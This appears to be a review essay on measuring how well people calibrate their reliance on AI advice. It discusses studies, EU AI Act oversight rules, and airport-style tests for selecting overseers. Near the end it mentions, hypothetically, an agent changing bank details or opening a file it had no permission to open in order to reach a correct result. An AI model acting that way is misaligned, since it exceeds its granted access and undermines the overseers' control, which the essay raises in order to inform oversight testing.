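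A small pilot suggests that problem difficulty may affect calibration. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and academic staff four maths problems of increasing difficulty. On the hardest, 48 percent of answers were right, but belief in the answers was about 35 percentage points higher. This is weak evidence because the last wave had only 23 people. The researchers also asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they thought the solution was correct, so the two figures may describe different people.

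### How advice changes confidence

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence before and after they received advice. In the first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. They could then request a plan from the AI and copy as much of it as they liked. People asked for advice more often when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI, which is consistent with the formula for deferring if their confidence was accurate.

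But this may not have been good judgement. The researchers had deliberately removed an important step from every AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the AI's text thoroughly and missed key information.

In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Those who received it were more confident both in the AI and in themselves, and because the assignment was random, the advice must have caused the difference. Confidence after using an AI therefore depends partly on the AI's text, and a reviewer might report high confidence because the AI wrote fluently. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a similar effect from earlier psychology research, in which people think less carefully about information that is easy to process.

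If the hospital asks Ana how sure she is before showing her the AI's label, it can measure whether she knows her own weak points. If it asks afterwards, her rating combines her view of her own answer with her view of the AI, and it may rise simply because the two agree. Both ratings could be useful, but studies that ask at different times are not directly comparable.

People's metacognition may also depend on how they divide the work with an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), people developed ideas with and without an AI, then tried to remember which parts had come from it. When they had worked alone, they were clearly more confident in right memories of where an idea came from than in wrong ones. The difference was moderate when the AI had both suggested and elaborated the idea, and negligible when the AI had done one step and the person had done the other. Mixed work is common in offices,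 so a reviewer who shows good metacognition alone may lose much of it in the shared work the hospital cares about.

### Do self-reports and behaviour agree?

Research on metacognition in general gives little reason to expect questionnaire scores to reflect how accurately people judge their own performance. Schraw and Dennison tested their original Metacognitive Awareness Inventory against a reading comprehension test. People who reported more knowledge about their own thinking expected to be better at monitoring their performance, and they did better on the test. But their scores on this part of the questionnaire were unrelated to how accurately they judged their performance. The AI version takes its metacognition questions from a short form of this inventory, so researchers would have to show that its scores are more closely related to the accuracy of people's judgments.

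The most relevant evidence on work with AI comes from the experiment by Kewenig and colleagues. Half of the participants wrote their first proposal with a scaffold, on-screen controls that asked them to state their goal and break the task into parts before the AI wrote anything. Everyone then wrote a second proposal without it. The scaffold group's proposals were slightly better both times, by 0.29 standard deviations on the first and 0.21 on the second. Yet this group rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control, so people's impressions poorly reflected what had helped them.

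After the first proposal, the scaffold group reported breaking the task into smaller steps more than the control group did, by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear difference in how specific the two groups said their goals were. A language model that was not told who had used the scaffold then graded the prompts from the second task, and its grades showed that the scaffold group had improved at both breaking down the task and setting specific goals. Kewenig and colleagues suggest that people notice a list of steps more easily than a clearer goal, which may just feel like knowing what one wants.

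That explanation is plausible but goes beyond the data. The self-reports were about the first task, while the graded prompts came from the second. The estimated change in reported goal-setting was 0.19 points, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.40, so participants may well have noticed some improvement. The scaffold had also displayed the steps, so people who reported breaking the task down may have been describing the software.

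A more informative comparison combines the control and scaffold groups. Before the experiment, participants rated themselves about 3.9 out of 5 on average for breaking tasks into smaller steps. In the second task, 119 of the 297 (40 percent) pasted in long passages of the assignment as a prompt, which the researchers scored as showing no planning. Pasting the assignment can be an efficient way to start, and some of these people may have planned in their heads, but there was no scorable evidence in their prompts of the habit they had described.

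No published study appears to have given people Sidra and Mason's scale and also measured their AUC or meta-d′. The correlation could be as weak as the one Verí found between self-rated and tested AI literacy, or stronger. A low correlation would not be conclusive, because with reliabilities of 0.40 for the behavioural score and 0.86 for the questionnaire, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.59. Researchers would need several sessions per person to test the questionnaire fairly.

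Until someone does this, the scale is best read as a record of how often people believe they plan and reflect when they use AI. A trainer could use it to start a conversation about working habits. The hospital should not take a high score as evidence that Ana knows when she is wrong, especially if she is applying for a job and can tell which answers look good.

Researchers could easily add confidence ratings to the tests of reliance they already use. In the two-step design, one extra question after the first answer would be enough to score metacognitive sensitivity. The ratings would also show whether people switch to the AI's answer mainly when they are unsure. Schemmer and colleagues collected such ratings in their hotel-review experiment, but 16 reviews are too few to score any one participant.

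## Is reliance calibration distinct from skill at the task?

How well people do with an AI seems to depend on more than how well they do alone. But no study appears to have isolated the ability to tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones from skill at the task itself. This is difficult because someone who knows the answer can reject wrong advice without thinking about the AI, so a good reliance score may only reflect skill at the task.

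### The same habits, different scores

Suppose Gita and Hugo review the same 100 invoices with an AI that is right on 80 percent of them. Gita is experienced and knows the right label for 60 invoices. Hugo is new and knows it for 20. Both are aware of which invoices they know, and they keep their own labels on those. On the others they guess, and then take the AI's label whatever it is. They are equally ready to defer when unsure and have equal insight into their own knowledge. If the AI's errors fall evenly across the invoices, their scores are as follows:

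| | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone | 80 | 60 |
| Right AI labels rejected | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Wrong AI labels rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| RAIR | 1 | 1 |
| RSR | 12/16 = 0.75 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Right final answers | 92 | 84 |

Gita's RSR is more than twice Hugo's, although they differ only in how much they know about invoices. Scoring only disagreements solved the problem of Carla, who never looked at the AI's labels, but it doesn't remove the effect of this difference in knowledge.

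Some scores cannot separate reliance calibration from skill at the task. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* counts a participant's reliance on a trial as appropriate if the final decision was correct. As the researchers acknowledge, in a yes/no task with fixed advice this is the same as accuracy, because the only ways to be right are to accept right advice or override wrong advice.

*In Search of Verifiability* proposes judging the person's strategy instead of the outcome. Under this definition, people rely appropriately if they defer whenever the AI's expected performance is better than their own. Gita and Hugo would both get full marks for deferring on the invoices they don't know, where the AI has an 80 percent chance of being right and they have a 50 percent chance. This is fairer, but researchers can apply it only if they know how likely each person is to be right on each kind of case.

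### Separate abilities for working alone and with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, by Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann (November 2026 version), is the most direct attempt to separate skill at the task from skill at working with AI. They reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine others while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The original researchers had assigned the model at random. The data cover 396 questions and 11,008 answers.

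People working alone got 55.5 percent of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71 percent and Llama alone got 39 percent. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. Llama helped even though it scored lower than people working alone, which suggests that people did more than copy its answers.

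To compare people who had answered different questions, the researchers used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. The basic formula is

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann modeled each person as having one ability when working alone and another when working with AI. They also let each question's difficulty change when an AI was available. A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and a person whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 percent chance.

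This model predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one ability per person, by 50.9 on a logarithmic scale (standard error 10.2). But this alone doesn't establish a distinct skill, because the variance in ability between people was 59 percent smaller with AI help than without it. A model with one ability per person can't represent this narrowing, so it could fit worse even if the people who were best without AI were always best with it.

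The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI is more informative. It was 0.34 (95 percent interval 0.15 to 0.54) when based on three solo questions, which measure solo ability very poorly. At that value, solo ability would account for only about 12 percent of the variance in ability with AI. Among participants who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79), so solo ability would account for about 41 percent of the variance, or 62 percent at the top of the interval.

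Even 0.64 may exaggerate how distinct the abilities are. The participants with six solo questions had answered them in two sets of three, and the researchers estimated solo ability separately for each set. The two estimates correlated at 0.82, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.98, after the model allowed for noise. Because even two measures of solo ability did not correlate perfectly, the fair comparison for 0.64 is 0.82 instead of 1, and the two intervals overlap. The model with two abilities still predicted better in this subgroup, by 21.0 with a standard error of 7.4, so the ability to work with AI is probably partly distinct, but it may be less distinct than the headline figure of 0.34 implies.

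### What the collaborative ability contains

This model does not separate reliance from the other skills used in working with a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann's collaborative ability includes deciding what to ask, writing the prompt, requesting clarification, checking the reply and deciding whether to accept it. Someone who writes excellent prompts but accepts every reply could therefore score as high as someone who writes mediocre prompts but catches the mistakes.

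Some results suggest that reliance explains only part of the benefit people get from working with an AI. People did better than they had alone even on questions that their AI couldn't solve by itself. Those who gained a lot on these questions also tended to gain a lot on questions the AI could solve, with a correlation of 0.80. The gains on questions the AI couldn't solve are hard to explain by people knowing when to accept its answer, so they probably drew something useful out of the conversation.

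Another part of the data comes closer to measuring reliance. The original researchers had randomly assigned some of the 667 participants to answer each question themselves before consulting the AI, and 343 people did so. In 1,395 cases, only the person or only the AI was right. For these cases, Riedl and Weidmann added the share of right answers people kept to the share of right AI answers they adopted, which amounts to RSR plus RAIR. A person who switched without regard to who was right would score 1 on average. These participants scored 1.47, with an interval from 1.42 to 1.53.

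So people's choices did depend on who was right, but the score has the same weakness as its parts. Gita would get 1.75 and Hugo 1.33, again only because of what they know about invoices. The researchers also counted the AI as right if it could usually answer the question alone, whatever it told the participant in the conversation. The 1.47 is an average for the group, so it doesn't show whether some people were consistently better at this than others.

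Riedl and Weidmann also examined what good collaborators do differently. They had a language model rate each person's prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, which is reasoning about what someone else knows and intends. Such signs include giving the AI information it would otherwise lack or asking it to reconsider a doubtful step. The ratings were more strongly related to performance with AI than to performance alone. The estimated effect was 0.40 when people worked alone (interval −0.16 to 0.99) and 0.65 larger with AI (interval for the difference 0.02 to 1.26).

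The first interval includes zero, but it also includes large effects, so these people may well have been better at solving problems alone too. The second barely excludes zero, and it included zero under some of the other statistical assumptions the researchers tried. A narrower rating that left out signs of rapport, such as greetings and thanks, gave a clearer difference of 1.53 (interval 0.48 to 2.57).

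The result is relevant because Ana can't judge when to defer to the AI without some idea of what it knows. But the ratings come from what people wrote to the AI. Their understanding may have helped them ask better questions without helping them reject wrong answers.

The researchers make no claims about individuals, because the test has too few questions to rank one person reliably. The models are also old. Current ones would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, so the best strategy would be to accept almost all their answers. A high score for collaborative ability might then reflect little more than willingness to accept advice.

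### Deference and judgement

Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar method to an experiment from 2021 in which people could not converse with the AI. Bansal and colleagues had shown 1,338 people an AI's answer and its confidence, usually with an explanation, while another 283 worked alone. The tasks were to tell whether book reviews and beer reviews were positive or negative, and to answer law-school admission questions. Because everyone who did a task with AI saw the same right and wrong advice, the researchers could estimate two properties for each person:

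- Judgement is a person's average performance across questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong.
- Deference is half the difference between the two, so a deferential person does better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong.

People's deference varied about half as much as their judgement on the book reviews, and nearly as much as their judgement on the other two tasks. On the law-school questions, deference had a standard deviation of 0.73. For someone who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly, one standard deviation more deference raises that chance to about 67 percent if the AI is right and lowers it to about 33 percent if the AI is wrong.

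The experiment is good evidence that people's readiness to accept advice differs for reasons other than skill. But deference is closer to acceptance bias than to reliance calibration. In the model, judgement includes both the ability to tell right advice from wrong and ordinary knowledge of the subject. The researchers couldn't separate these because nobody worked both alone and with the AI. They isolated deference, which a hospital could change by telling reviewers how accurate the AI is, but the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is harder to change, remains mixed with skill.

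On the 23 questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice were on average 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate than people working alone, depending on the task, and they were less accurate on every one of those questions. Across the three tasks, people achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the improvement they would have gained by taking the AI's answer exactly when it was right. People could have differed considerably in discrimination, but the experiment couldn't show whether they did.

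### Holding skill constant

Another approach is to measure people's skill without AI and then compare people of equal skill. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to judge how likely it was that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. The researchers randomly assigned 493 of the participants to see an AI's estimates on half of the photographs. The researchers used the other half, which participants judged without AI, to measure each participant's accuracy and calibration, meaning how close average confidence came to average accuracy.

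The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average. Among people of equal skill, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. Controlling for scores on a 14-question intelligence test hardly changed this figure. More skilled people and more intelligent people gained less, so general ability can't simply explain why well-calibrated people gained more.

Such a result could still come from an unreliable measure of skill. If a reliance score and later job performance each correlate at 0.60 with real skill and have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.36 with each other. Controlling for a perfect measure of skill would reduce this correlation to zero. Controlling for a skill test with a reliability of 0.90 would leave a correlation of 0.05, and a reliability of 0.50 would leave 0.22. Researchers could mistake what remains for a separate ability.

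Caplin and colleagues tested in two ways whether calibration was only a proxy for badly measured skill. If so, it should also have predicted accuracy among the 239 people who never saw the AI, and it did not. A statistical correction for measurement error made the estimated effect of calibration larger, though less precise.

The study therefore makes a strong case that something other than skill affects who gains from AI. That factor is not discrimination, because Finn would count as almost perfectly calibrated here even though his confidence carried no information about which of his answers were right. This kind of calibration seems mainly to help people defer about as often as they should. Consistent with this, less confident people lost out more when the AI was wrong, and more confident people lost out more when it was right.

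*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), by one of the researchers on the photograph study, repeated the analysis with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The AI raised their accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09 to 90.61 percent. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an additional 0.49 points on average (p = 0.026).

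That extends the finding from online volunteers to experts, but the evidence is fragile. In nine of the 15 alternative analyses Martin reports, the effect of calibration was not significant at the 5 percent level. All 15 found an effect in the same direction, and several used fewer radiologists, so the effect may be real but small. All the radiologists worked with AI at some point, so the study lacked a comparison group like the one that helped rule out badly measured skill as an explanation in the photograph study.

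An experiment that trains people to be better calibrated could in theory avoid these statistical problems, but the training can also improve their skill. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) tested ways to match participants' self-confidence to their accuracy. When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI, and their final answers were more accurate than the AI's. But their first answers, before any advice, were right 78 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the AI. Untrained participants did not outperform the AI before or after its advice. The researchers acknowledge that better first answers and better reliance may both have contributed to the trained group's final accuracy.

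### Changing the cases and the AI

Researchers could instead give each person cases matched to their skill. Perception researchers commonly present a harder case after two right answers in a row and an easier one after each wrong answer, which keeps each person's accuracy at about 71 percent. Gita would then get difficult invoices and Hugo easy ones. Caplin and colleagues also adjusted the difficulty of their photographs, but they did so for the whole group, so participants still differed in skill.

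Harder invoices may be harder for the AI too. To keep the test fair, researchers would have to select the AI's labels so that Gita and Hugo see the same share of wrong ones.

Even then, two people with equal accuracy can know different things. Eva and Finn were equally accurate alone, but only Eva could tell from her confidence which answers to keep, so she gained more from the AI. Finn may have had equally good evidence about every invoice. Eva would then appear to rely on the AI more skilfully even if both made the best possible use of what they knew.

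Researchers could reduce this problem by collecting confidence ratings and comparing each person's performance with the best that their own knowledge allows. Guo and colleagues use a benchmark that is similar in that it depends on the person's answers as well as the AI's.

Another design changes the AI while keeping the person and the type of case the same. Someone who is right 70 percent of the time might work with an AI that is right 60 percent of the time in one block and 90 percent in another. If all the cases seem equally hard to them, they should mostly keep their own answer when they disagree with the AI in the first block, and mostly take the AI's in the second. Knowing more about invoices wouldn't by itself cause this shift. But the person needs a way to find out how accurate the AI is. Researchers can state its accuracy, which tests whether people act on a number, or give feedback,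 which tests how quickly people learn.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate that when GPT-4o couldn't solve a question, its users went from a right answer to a wrong one 10.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.9 percent for Llama's users. People with GPT-4o, the better AI, were therefore no more easily misled when it failed, which hints that its successes hadn't made them careless. These figures come from a statistical simulation and compare different people, so they can't show how any one person adjusts to a better AI.

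Changing which cases the AI gets wrong would be a sharper test than changing how many it gets wrong. The AI might misread foreign invoices in one block and handwritten ones in the next, with the same overall accuracy. If Ana gets feedback and shifts her suspicion from the AI's labels on foreign invoices to its labels on handwritten ones, she is responding to the AI, because her knowledge of invoices has hardly changed. Someone who relied only on that knowledge would treat the two blocks alike. The size of the shift could be used to score discrimination with much of the task skill removed. However, the shift is a difference between two noisy scores, so measuring it for one person would take many cases.

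### A test against rival explanations

These designs would produce a better reliance score, but researchers would still need to show that it measures something new. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to do this, the multitrait-multimethod study, in which researchers measure several properties in several ways and examine all the correlations. Different measures of the same property should correlate with each other, and more strongly than measures of different properties that share a format.

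For reliance calibration, a few hundred people could complete two unrelated tasks, such as checking invoices and checking medical claims, each with two AI systems. The researchers would score their discrimination both from accepted and rejected labels and from errors planted in a longer text. They would also measure skill at each task without AI, and intelligence with two kinds of test, and give people questionnaires on trust and reliance. After correction for noise, the rival explanations predict different patterns:

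| Correlation | A distinct tendency | Task skill | Intelligence | Person, AI and task together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on two unrelated tasks | High | Low | Moderate | Low |
| The same, among people of equal intelligence | High | Low | Near zero | Low |
| Reliance and solo skill at the same task | Low | High | Moderate | Could be either |
| Reliance on the same task with two AI systems | High | High | Moderate | Low |

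Intelligence is a serious alternative explanation for correlated reliance scores because it helps people with many tasks. If reliance scores on two tasks each correlated at 0.60 with intelligence and had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.36. A researcher who hadn't measured intelligence could mistake that correlation for evidence of a general talent for relying on AI.

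The questionnaires would show how much scores depend on the format of the measure. If a reliance questionnaire correlated at 0.60 with a trust questionnaire but at only 0.15 with scored reliance, it would mostly measure how people describe themselves.

No published study appears to have done this for reliance, but two papers report a general factor in how well people perform tasks with AI. In *From G-Factor to A-Factor* (2025), a single factor accounted for 44 percent of the variance in how 85 people performed on various tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* reports a general factor for tasks with ChatGPT. It also reports that some people did consistently well over the years in chess tournaments where humans play with AI help, even after the researchers controlled for how well the person and the AI played separately. A similar pattern appeared over three rounds of renju, a five-in-a-row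 board game.

The chess and renju results are stronger evidence for a lasting ability because they cover more than one occasion and account for skill at the game, whereas a general factor alone could reflect intelligence. But all these studies measured how well people performed with AI, so, like Riedl and Weidmann's collaborative ability, their measures don't isolate reliance calibration. Someone who plays well with a computer may know when to overrule it, or may just be quicker at using it to explore promising moves.

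### Trait or situation?

Perhaps people have no general tendency to rely on AI well or badly. Whether Ana catches a wrong label depends on what she knows about the invoice, how this AI tends to fail and whether its failures are visible in this task. If any of these changes, her score may change too. On this view, good reliance depends on the combination of person, system and task, so it makes little sense to ask how well calibrated Ana is in general.

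Guo and colleagues' framework gives this view some support. They calculate the right level of reliance from how the person's answers, the AI's answers and the truth are related, so the right level for Ana can't be worked out from her answers alone. If neither she nor the AI had any useful information, every level of reliance would give equally bad results.

But this argument only shows that the right level of reliance depends on the situation. The right driving speed also depends on the road, the car and the weather, yet some drivers are generally better than others at adjusting to them. People could likewise differ in how well they adjust their reliance, even if the right level is different for every AI.

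The evidence is mixed, and most of it concerns how much advice people accept. Schultze (2018) recounts a 2009 experiment in which some participants often ignored their adviser, others consistently averaged the adviser's estimate with their own, and others mixed the two strategies. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), each person's rate of over-reliance was stable throughout the experiment, and the researchers describe it as an individual trait. All participants were equally expert, so expertise can't explain why some over-relied more than others. But they did only one game-like task, and the researchers suspect that the reasons for people's behaviour depend on the task.

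The same researchers found only marginal correlations between over-reliance and personality, including the Big Five traits. Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust after each decision because earlier studies they cite found that a general propensity to trust didn't predict reliance either. These results count against the idea that existing personality tests can identify people who rely on AI badly, but they don't rule out a trait that those tests miss.

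Riedl and Weidmann describe collaborative ability as a stable trait, partly because they found no sign that some people gained more from AI on hard questions and others on easy ones. Their analysis could reliably detect such differences only if they were at least 16 percent as large as the overall variation in how much people gained. A more important limitation is that each person used one AI and answered questions from one subject in a single session, so the study shows stability across nine similar questions but not across systems, tasks or months. Their results also show change within people. When someone's prompts showed more theory of mind than usual, the AI's replies tended to be better, though the same language model graded both the prompts and the replies.

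To decide between the views, researchers would have to test the same people with several AI systems on several tasks, and repeat each combination months later with fresh cases. Riedl and Weidmann outline a version of their statistical model that could separate a person's general ability from how well that person works with a particular AI. They couldn't estimate it because nobody in their data used both AI models.

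The results of such a study might look like one of these two cases, where each column divides the real differences between people on one task with one AI:

| Source of the differences | Mostly a trait | Mostly the situation |
|---|---|---|
| The person in general | 70% | 10% |
| The person with this AI | 10% | 35% |
| The person on this task | 10% | 35% |
| The person with this AI on this task | 10% | 20% |
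| Correlation if only the AI changes | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Correlation if the AI and the task change | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Each correlation is the sum of the contributions from the sources that stay the same. If only the AI changes, the person's general tendency and their knowledge of the task still count, so the correlation is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 in the first case and 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 in the second. The general tendency would count as evidence for reliance calibration in particular only if it also remained after researchers controlled for intelligence and for skill at each task.

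The answer might differ for acceptance bias and discrimination, so researchers should analyse them separately. Plausibly, a person's general readiness to accept advice carries over from one AI to another, while their ability to spot an AI's errors depends largely on experience with the particular system and task.

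## Could these tests help select human overseers?

European law will require many organisations to assign competent people to oversee their AI systems, but it doesn't require anyone to test those people. An employer who wanted to use a test anyway would gain little from the existing questionnaires. A sample of the actual work, with known errors planted in it, seems more promising, and many airports already use similar tests to hire security staff.

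### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Ana's invoice system would probably not count as high-risk, but the hospital would have to follow these rules if it used AI in recruitment. The main provisions are Articles 14 and 26, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages.

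Article 14 mainly concerns providers, the companies that develop AI systems. They must design a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting output that is right.

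Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define competence or name a test, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The hospital could presumably cite a test result as evidence of competence, but also a course or years of experience.

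*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 without otherwise changing them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on both articles, and these could clarify what competence means.

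The amendment also weakened the rule on AI literacy in Article 4. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Even before the change, the European Commission had said that employers didn't have to measure what their staff knew. The think tank interface instead favours requiring knowledge that depends on a worker's role and that employers can measure. It also reports that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires.

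Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Awareness also may not help much, since urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance in Peters and Scharlau's experiments.

### What a weak predictor buys

Suppose that half of all candidates would do well as overseers, and that the hospital hires those who score in the top half on a test. If test scores and later performance follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of *r*, the share of hired candidates who do well is

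0.5 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50 percent, the same as a lottery, and a correlation of 1 gives 100 percent. The table applies this to two correlations from the research on trust questionnaires: the average of 0.15 in Patton's review of automation studies, and the 0.37 between TAIGHA's trust items and following an AI's health advice. The last column shows what would happen if the hospital could afford to hire only the top tenth.

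| Correlation | Top half hired: share who do well | Top tenth hired: share who do well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lottery) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 55% | 60% |
| 0.37 | 62% | 75% |

If the hospital filled ten posts from 20 candidates by lottery, it would hire five good overseers on average. Using the test, it would hire about 5.5 at the lower correlation and 6.2 at the higher one (0.37). Even at the higher correlation, for every 100 candidates the hospital would turn away about 19 who would have done well and hire about 19 who would not.

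These figures are high estimates, because both correlations concern how much people rely on a system, not how well they judge when to rely on it. The correlation between trust and good oversight could be close to zero, or even negative if the AI performs poorly.

A small gain can still be worthwhile if an employer fills thousands of posts, the questionnaire takes five minutes, and the scores add to what the employer already knows about the candidates.

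### Rare errors

A performance test doesn't depend on how candidates describe themselves, but it can't score them unless the AI makes errors. Ana's AI is wrong on 20 invoices out of 100. If the hospital bought an AI that was wrong only once in 100 cases, a test of 200 cases would contain two errors on average, and about 13 percent of such tests would contain none.

Two errors are too few to score a candidate reliably, because a reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run would catch both a quarter of the time and miss both a quarter of the time. At a 1% error rate, giving each candidate 20 natural errors would take 2,000 cases, or about 33 hours at one minute each.

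The usual remedy is to seed errors by replacing some correct labels with wrong ones. Seeding 20 errors among 200 cases makes the test feasible, but for a reviewer who catches half of them, the standard error of the measured catch rate is 0.11. The test could therefore distinguish a very good reviewer from a very bad one but could not rank the many people in between.

Seeding also changes how people behave, because people are less inclined to report a target when targets are rare. Suppose a reviewer tells wrong labels from right ones with a d′ of 2. In the test she soon notices that errors are common, so she overrides 5 percent of the right labels and catches 64 percent of the wrong ones. At work she overrides only 0.5 percent of the right labels. In the bell-curve model she catches 28 percent of the wrong ones there, although her ability to tell them apart is the same. A score based only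 on the share of errors caught in the test would badly overstate how well she protects the hospital.

Seeded errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. Test designers can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, but an overseer may be needed most when the AI fails in a way nobody expected.

### The example of airport security

Airport screening is a precedent for testing people who search for rare problems, since hardly any passenger carries a bomb. But it doesn't show how to test reliance on AI, because the screeners in these studies judged X-ray images of bags themselves.

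*Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) evaluated the X-Ray Object Recognition Test as a way to choose new screeners. Candidates see 256 X-ray images of bags for four seconds each and decide whether each bag is safe. Half the bags contain a gun or a knife. Novices already know what these look like, so the test mainly measures whether candidates can recognise an object that is rotated, partly covered or surrounded by clutter. The researchers believe training improves this ability only partly, which is a good reason to select for it.

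The test is reliable, with alphas of at least 0.88 and split-half reliabilities above 0.77. Among 86 working screeners, scores correlated at 0.41 (95 percent interval about 0.22 to 0.57) with how well they detected fake threats on the job over 17 months. Hiring the top half on a test with this correlation would raise the share of good screeners from 50 to about 63 percent. However, the correlation could be different among applicants, because job experience may have affected both of the screeners' scores.

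Hardmeier and colleagues also compared 101 screeners hired with the help of the test with 453 hired without it. About a year after they were hired, the selected group scored about 1.6 standard deviations higher on a separate test with many kinds of prohibited items. Selection alone can't explain a gap that large. Even if the two tests correlated at 0.61 among applicants, as they did among the 453 screeners, employers would have had to hire only about the top 1 percent of applicants to produce it.

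Other differences between the groups must therefore have contributed. The selected screeners were 35 years old on average and the others 49. After adjustment for age and experience, the gap shrank to about 0.7 standard deviations, which selection could plausibly produce. But the selected group had about one year of experience and everyone in the other group had at least two, so the study couldn't compare people with equal experience. Its results are encouraging but don't establish how much the test contributed.

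*Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (2019) reports that many European airports use tests of this kind when hiring, so employers apparently find the evidence good enough. The research centre CASRA markets the X-Ray Object Recognition Test as "scientifically proven" in *Assessing the potential of future X-ray Screeners*. Schwaninger, who worked on the 2006 study, is now affiliated with CASRA, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

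Airports also keep testing screeners after they are hired. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many X-ray machines project images of fake threats onto some real bags, then show the screener that the threat was fake. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few fake threats to take extra training and pass a test before they resume screening.

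The fake threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34 percent had artefacts, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying openly on a small purse. The figure was 65 percent for images with loose items in a tray and 8 percent for those with a bag or suitcase. A screener who learned to spot artefacts could score well and still miss a real weapon. The share of fake threats detected is also a poor score by itself, because someone who flagged every bag would detect them all.

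The hospital could adapt this method by inserting a few wrong labels into Ana's normal work. At 20 a month, it would have 240 after a year, enough to estimate her detection rate with a standard error of about 0.03. That is far more precise than any test she could take in an afternoon. The software would have to correct each planted error before the hospital paid the invoice. In medicine, simulated cases would be safer, because a planted error could harm a patient if the correction failed.

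The airport test also suggests that an employer doesn't need to know whether reliance calibration is a separate trait. The X-Ray Object Recognition Test is close to a sample of the job, and an airport can use it without knowing exactly which abilities it measures. If the hospital tests candidates on real invoices with the AI's labels, the score will mix invoice knowledge with judgement about the AI, but Ana needs both. But the result applies only to similar work, so calling it a certificate of reliance calibration in general would be misleading.

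### Supervising AI agents

A sample of the work is harder to build when the AI is an agent, a system that acts by itself. If the hospital's next system paid invoices as well as labelling them, Ana would have to decide which accounts it could access, notice if it changed a supplier's bank details and know how to undo a wrong payment. Her RAIR and RSR don't measure any of these skills.

Verí lists skills that such supervision could require, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs, recognising when new evidence makes its plan obsolete, keeping a working version to return to, and asking for proof when an agent reports that it has finished. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers the full set. Of the 20 instruments or families of instruments in the review, Verí judged that 17 had no content on supervising agents. These are one person's ratings, and the search did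 not aim to find every instrument, so a suitable test might still exist.

Research on how people supervise agents also suggests that a test of finished outputs would miss much of the job. In a study that Verí describes, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the result. An agent can also reach a correct result by opening a file it had no permission to open. A test would therefore have to record what candidates allowed the agent to do as well as whether the result was right.

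Verí proposes a workplace assessment with four layers:

| Layer | What it covers | Candidate instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Knowledge of AI | Short form of AICOS, or GLAT |
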